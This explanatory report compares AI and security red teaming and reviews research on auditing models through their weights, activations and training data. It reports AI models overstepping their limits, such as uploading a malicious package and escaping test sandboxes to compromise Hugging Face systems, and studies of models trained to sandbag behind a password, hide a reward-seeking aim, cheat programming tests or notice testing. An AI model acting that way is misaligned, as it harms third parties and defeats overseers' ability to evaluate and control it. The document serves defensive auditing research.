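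Anthropic's first diagnosis was similar. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September, it reported a fourth incident with the same partner and revised its view, saying that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

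The company's researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. In the replays, it still took offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

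A conventional security report might have recommended only closing the connection. That recommendation would have been correct, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it wouldn't have addressed the models' recklessness, which can matter even when nothing is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

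In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of certain security tests in which they weren't supposed to have internet access. They exploited flaws in shared software and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one of the flaws let the models make internet requests through an internal service. Microsoft's video application had the same class of flaw, but here the attacker was the model under test. A reviewer who knew the pattern could have asked which machines near the models had internet access, and whether those machines would make requests for a model.

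Poor communication made things worse. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but its significance wasn't clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. An auditor's reporting skills, especially explaining why an odd observation matters, might have helped more than another technical discovery.

Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk at the time. The incidents of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. Their suggestion that security teams could draw on methods for handling insider threats, such as a dishonest employee, now looks more useful. A security team that already plans for an employee misusing internal tools can ask many of the same questions about a model.

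### Is AI red teaming a branch of security red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues argue that security red-teaming should extend to AI. Their main reason is that real attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in a model or in the software around it. A red team that tests only one of them therefore imitates an attacker poorly. They also note that security red teams adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Extending the profession's existing tools, rules and reporting systems to AI should be cheaper than building new ones.

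In the review they cite, the stages covered by the AI and security papers barely overlapped, which supports their claim that the two groups work separately. But published papers don't capture everything teams do. A company team may scan every target and not consider that worth writing about. The review also can't show that merged teams would find more flaws. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes similar recommendations, including formal threat models and better communication with the people who run and defend a system.

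Some people think software and AI differ in kind, and that each needs testers who specialise in its problems. Some of them want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, or separate bounty programmes with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind even if the systems are different.

The cases allow a rough test of both positions. If AI and software problems were mostly separate, most failures should involve only one of them:

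| Case | Flaw in ordinary software or its setup | Model misled or misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's video application | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's combined operation | Unclear | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes |
| The burglary scene, on a model alone | No | Yes |

Four of the six application cases clearly involved both, which supports Sinha and colleagues' argument for combined teams, at least for applications. The cases are weak evidence of how common each type of failure is, because companies and researchers publish the incidents they find most striking, and a chain of several flaws is more striking than an outdated component.

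Sinha and colleagues go too far in their reply about vulnerabilities. David C's comparison shows that SQL injection and prompt injection differ in a way that matters to the person fixing them. Sinha and colleagues partly accept this when they discuss AI flaws with no known fix, but they treat such flaws as extreme cases of a problem security teams already handle. Whether these flaws are different in kind depends partly on how "different in kind" is defined.

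The burglary scene is a harder case for their position because it involves no stolen data and no broken permission. Testers can use a security framework to record and report the scene, but not to judge it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that much of the thinking in AI red teaming comes from its adversarial roots. They argue that red teaming therefore covers narrow slices of AI risk, such as those easy to measure or already in the news. Moving the whole field into security could narrow that coverage further.

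*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes two conditions for deciding which AI failures belong in a penetration test. The tester must show a feasible way for an attacker to influence the system, and must connect the resulting behaviour to a violation of what the system is supposed to achieve. The email that made an assistant add a fact about penguins to its summary meets the first condition but hardly the second. If the same method made the assistant forward a contract, it would meet both. The burglary scene might meet neither, but it could still be worth reporting to the people who train the model.

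The paper also argues that the two practices should converge, and that a penetration test of an AI system is incomplete if it examines only the infrastructure. It lists nine kinds of expertise that such a test may need, including cloud security, model evaluation, human factors and knowledge of the field where people will use the system. Few individuals could cover all nine, so the proposal effectively requires a mixed team.

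Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI red teams concentrate too much on models and should learn from cybersecurity, but they object to treating red teaming as strictly adversarial. They think it should examine the assumptions behind a system and begin before anyone builds it. They propose testing both the model and the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

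This approach would suit several of the cases. Before anyone wrote Copilot's filters, a reviewer could have asked whether a stranger's email needed to be in the same input as an employee's private files. Reddy and Gujral similarly say that EchoLeak fails if an assistant never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. In Anthropic's case, the mistaken assumption lay between two companies, where a team that only attacked the model wouldn't have looked. But such questions can easily seem obvious in hindsight, and the paper doesn't test whether teams using its framework would ask the right ones. A framework that covers everything from training data to retirement may also leave a small team unsure where to start.

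Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes cybersecurity practices will transfer to AI, and that this assumption "may not hold" because AI systems behave probabilistically and operate in complicated social settings. This doubt seems more justified for the model than for the system around it. In the application cases, testers could use established methods to map permissions, check components and find trusted services that would act on anyone's request. Experience with ordinary software was less reliable for judging whether a flaw was exploitable, whether a repair was complete and, in Anthropic's case, whether a misconfigured network was the only cause.

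## How much does access to a model's weights and training data help a tester?

In most of the application cases, testers could examine the software around the model without looking inside the model itself. A developer can also give testers the weights, the training data or the records of how its staff built the model. The evidence that this access helps is more mixed than it is for source code and design documents, which save auditors of ordinary software a lot of work. Tools that read a network's internals have often done no better than well-chosen questions, but training a model further, which also requires its weights, has exposed hidden abilities that questions missed.

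### What corresponds to source code

A model's weights are most like a compiled program, the bare processor instructions that remain after a compiler strips the names and comments from source code. Someone who has only those instructions can still run the program, pause it, inspect its memory and change a step to see what happens. Security researchers routinely do this with commercial software and malware, and call it reverse engineering. Someone with a model's weights can likewise run the model, stop the calculation at any layer (one of the stages through which a network processes its input), and read or alter the activations, the numbers computed at that point.

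The comparison between weights and a compiled program fails because a compiled program starts as source code that a person wrote. Each of its instructions has a fixed meaning, and a reverse engineer can often recover a readable approximation of the source. Nobody wrote source code for the weights, so there is none to recover. The programs that train and run a model do have source code, but that code could be identical for a polite model and a rude one.

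A tester who finds a strange habit in a model can search the training data for the cause, much as a software auditor who finds a strange line of code can check the record of changes to see who added it and why. Faulty training examples are about the closest thing a model has to faulty lines of code. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an investigation of this habit led to training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

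A model's behavior is usually harder to trace to its training data than a software flaw is to a code change. A code change alters particular lines and a programmer can undo it, whereas a training example adjusts all the weights slightly, and many examples together can teach something that none of them contains. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data, so a search for it would have found nothing.

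A behaviour specification is the closest thing an AI model has to a requirements document. But it covers only what the developer intended, so it wouldn't include an aim that training produced by accident.

### The argument for deeper access

In 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares this to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. It argues that auditors should have the weights as well as "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

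With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to calculate attacks instead of guessing them. Some attacks calculated this way on open models also worked on closed ones, and were among the most effective against them at the time. An auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a small set of examples), which can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

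Casper and colleagues also hoped that looking inside a model could help show that a flaw is absent, which no number of clean replies can do. For example, if nothing in a model's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't pander to users' politics, since it could hardly treat the two groups differently. But when a user states their political views, a capable model will almost certainly represent those views in its activations, whether or not it panders. The auditor would then have to find out how the model uses the information, which is much harder.

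Access to the training data helps in a more straightforward way, because some flaws are in the data itself. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets. A tester who only queried the finished model could suspect that the data contained such material but couldn't confirm it.

A developer that gives testers its weights risks having its most valuable asset stolen, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also acknowledge that on-site work is costly, and that nobody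 has yet designed an interface both flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Black-box tests carry fewer risks, work on any kind of model and show the system's actual behaviour. The last advantage has weakened since then, because models now often detect testing.

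Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Later experiments have given it some support, at least where the inside access consists of tools for reading activations.

### A hunt for a hidden aim

To test whether auditors can find a hidden flaw, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, an exercise they call an auditing game.

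The aim was to get high scores from a reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. A model with this aim gives the answers it has learned to expect will score well, even when they don't suit the user. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading activations, was one of the techniques that led auditors to the answer.

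The game showed that people can uncover an aim a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to measure how much any kind of access helps. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Even the clearest possible result, with two teams succeeding with a certain tool and two failing without it, would happen by chance one time in six. The teams' skills also vary, and nobody can replay the game once they know the answer.

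AI agents can replay the auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and reads its activations. A single agent solved the game only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The winning agents relied on reading activations and searching the training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

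A better tool can partly make up for not having the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a tool that describes a model's activations in English. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and some did so without seeing the data that had produced the model's hidden aim.

### What a tester reads inside a network

An activation in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

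*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the activation, each *d* is a pattern called a feature, and each *a* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many features at once, so nearly all the *a*'s are zero. Researchers then label the features, often by asking a language model what the passages that activate each feature have in common.

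The tester sends the model some text and gets back a list of the features active on each token, with labels such as "criticism of governments" or "polite refusals". The list can be very long, and most of it describes the text itself. Cywiński and colleagues ranked features by multiplying their average strength by log(1/*f*), where *f* is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on half of all tokens gets a multiplier of about 0.7, and one active on a thousandth of them gets 6.9, so a rare feature ranks above a common one of equal strength.

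A tester with access to a model's internals needs much the same judgement as someone sorting through a scanner's alerts. In *AuditBench*, one model had learned to express scepticism about laws regulating AI. An agent that could only chat with the model found this in 1 of 16 runs. An agent with a sparse autoencoder saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The tool gave the agents a good clue by showing features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but they asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

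Testers also benefit from knowing what a normal reading looks like. Cywiński and colleagues ran their tools on the original models, which had not yet been trained to keep a secret, and confirmed that those readings gave little or no help in guessing it. An absent feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the dictionary may have no entry for that concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool returns sentences instead of labels. One network describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes get details wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. Interpreting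 the descriptions takes less mathematics than building the tool, but it requires scepticism even when they read well.

### Do these tools beat good questions?

In the broadest comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained every model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

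Some methods don't need the weights but need more control than a chat window gives. The agent could have the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or complete a reply the agent had begun. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
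| Continuing raw text, assisted | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | No | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply, assisted | No | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, unassisted | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did so badly partly because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

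Other tools for reading or altering internals did better, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models that had learned it from sample conversations. When the researchers used a stronger method to train the models not to confess, the tools lowered success on both kinds of model, by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

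The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is weak by today's standards. It often ignored useful tools or misunderstood their output, and an experienced person or a stronger model might have got more from them. But the assisted methods succeeded with the same agent, so it could find many of the behaviours when the evidence was easy to use.

Cywiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with three kinds of secret-keeping model. In two of the three, methods such as having the model complete a partly written reply uncovered the secret over 90% of the time. Reading activations usually helped, but less. It looked far more effective on the secret-word model in an earlier draft, because the researchers hadn't mixed enough unrelated conversation into the training. This made traces of the secret much stronger in the activations than they would be in a realistic case.

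The comparison also depends on whether the model can be persuaded to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with one further source of information, and had to predict other decisions by the same model:

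| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation taught | True explanation taught | False explanation taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The gradient method estimates how strongly each fact pushed the model towards yes or no. Circuit tracing tries to map the chain of features behind an answer. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, the gradient method gained about four or five points over the ten decisions alone, and the other two tools showed no improvement beyond what chance could explain. The gradient method's lead grew to about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions, so access to internals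 may help more when a tester can ask only a few questions.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. The gain in accuracy is at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what questioning has already revealed. *I* is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits, so a value of 0.02 allows a gain of at most ten percentage points. If a tester could have learned the same things by questioning the model, *I* is zero, and even a perfect analyst gains nothing from the tool, however accurate its readings are.

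In the comments on the online announcement of *AuditBench*, one reader was surprised that internal tools didn't outperform other tools even on models trained to resist questioning, and called this meaningful evidence against using internal tools for audits. Another replied that the result was mainly evidence against existing tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. Both points seem fair, but a company that has to audit a model now can use only the tools that exist.

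### When a model hides its abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers' access increased partway through. The game was about sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. A dangerous model could pass for a harmless one by sandbagging.

One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless their input contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. The auditors, a group of three or four people, had the weights throughout. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours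 and could also fine-tune the models. The percentages show how strongly they suspected each model:

| Model | What it really did | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
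| Yew | Honest; a small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. They had even named Cedar the only model fit for release.

The probes had flagged Cedar in many first-phase tests, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason for doubt, because the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also triggered the probes. They checked each probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether its score rose. On Oak it didn't, so they rightly ignored that probe. Testers of ordinary software similarly check a scanner by running it on a program with a known flaw.

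Fine-tuning helped the most. The auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores jumped on many tests, which shouldn't happen if a model is truly weak. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to show that Oak was sandbagging. But Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also improved by ten points on one test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more confidently for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

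The second phase gave the auditors more time as well as more access, and only one team took part, so the game can't separate the two effects. It does show that auditors can use weights they can't interpret. With permission to change Cedar's weights, they could fine-tune it and compare its scores before and after without understanding its internals.

Anthropic had better results with models trained to sabotage the company openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three such models and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

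### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these experiments used model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the method used to plant a behaviour strongly affects how well internal tools can read it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the choice of behaviour also affects this. In medical models with a planted racial bias, all three internal tools helped an AI auditor identify the bias. But in those with a planted age bias, steering, which alters the model's activations, reduced the auditor's success rate by 21 percentage points.

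A tester outside the laboratory has to deal with failures that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of these from ordinary conversations and investigated them by editing the prompts. In one, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a short program that picks a random number. The program's inputs were called "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 tries, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Each investigation cost only a dollar or two.

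Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading activations helps to predict such results. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of three tools, including sparse autoencoders and the one that describes activations in English, than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. Several of the researchers had helped to build these tools, so they had reason to want a better result.

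One possible reason planted flaws are easier to find is that a planted secret shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, so it stands out. The cause of a natural failure is usually already in the text, like the names "max" and "min". The tools detected both the names and the mistake, but their output almost never identified the names as the cause. Descriptions in English stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

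The same researchers re-examined four published cases in which the English-language tool had suggested why a model misbehaved, including the case of the answers in Russian. They report that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. But only someone with access to the training data could confirm that it contained the mismatched translations.

The tools may be more useful for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. These signs were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A working detector would produce this pattern, but nobody can check the results against what the model actually represents.

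### Do reverse engineers have a head start?

Some habits from reverse engineering seem likely to carry over. Reverse engineers form a guess about an unreadable program, change something and watch the result, much as Karvonen and colleagues did with prompts. They also compare a program before and after an update to find out what changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent did this with models, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. This method needs a copy of the earlier model, which an outside tester may not get.

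Yew's makers had padded a small model with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its padded size to be more capable, and took its weakness as a sign of sandbagging. A reverse engineer might also have been suspicious, but because of the padding, which would have been a better reason. Malware writers often use useless code as a disguise, and idle layers should be fairly easy to spot in the weights. The game's rules barred the auditors from working out which original model each target came from, so they may not have felt free to look for such layers.

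Other reverse-engineering habits could mislead a tester. Oak's password was the spacing in its tool descriptions. It performed normally if the lines began with two spaces and badly if they began with four. In a compiled program, a reverse engineer could look for the instruction that checks the spacing and read what follows from it. Oak has no such instruction to find because its weights produce the effect together.

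Reverse engineers know that finding a word in a program is different from finding the code that uses it. The word "password" in a file may belong to a login check or a help page. Zhong and colleagues found roughly the same problem with most tools that inspect a model's internals. The tools' readings mainly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model's rule used them. For the best gradient method, whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in scores, compared with about 2% or less for the other kinds of tool.

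Nobody appears to have measured whether reverse engineers are better than other people at auditing models from the inside. Most of the experiments used AI agents as auditors, and the sandbagging game had only one human team. In a fair comparison, reverse engineers and machine-learning researchers would get the same weights and introduction to the tools. The test would also need to include natural failures, because success with planted ones might only show who is quicker to notice something out of place.
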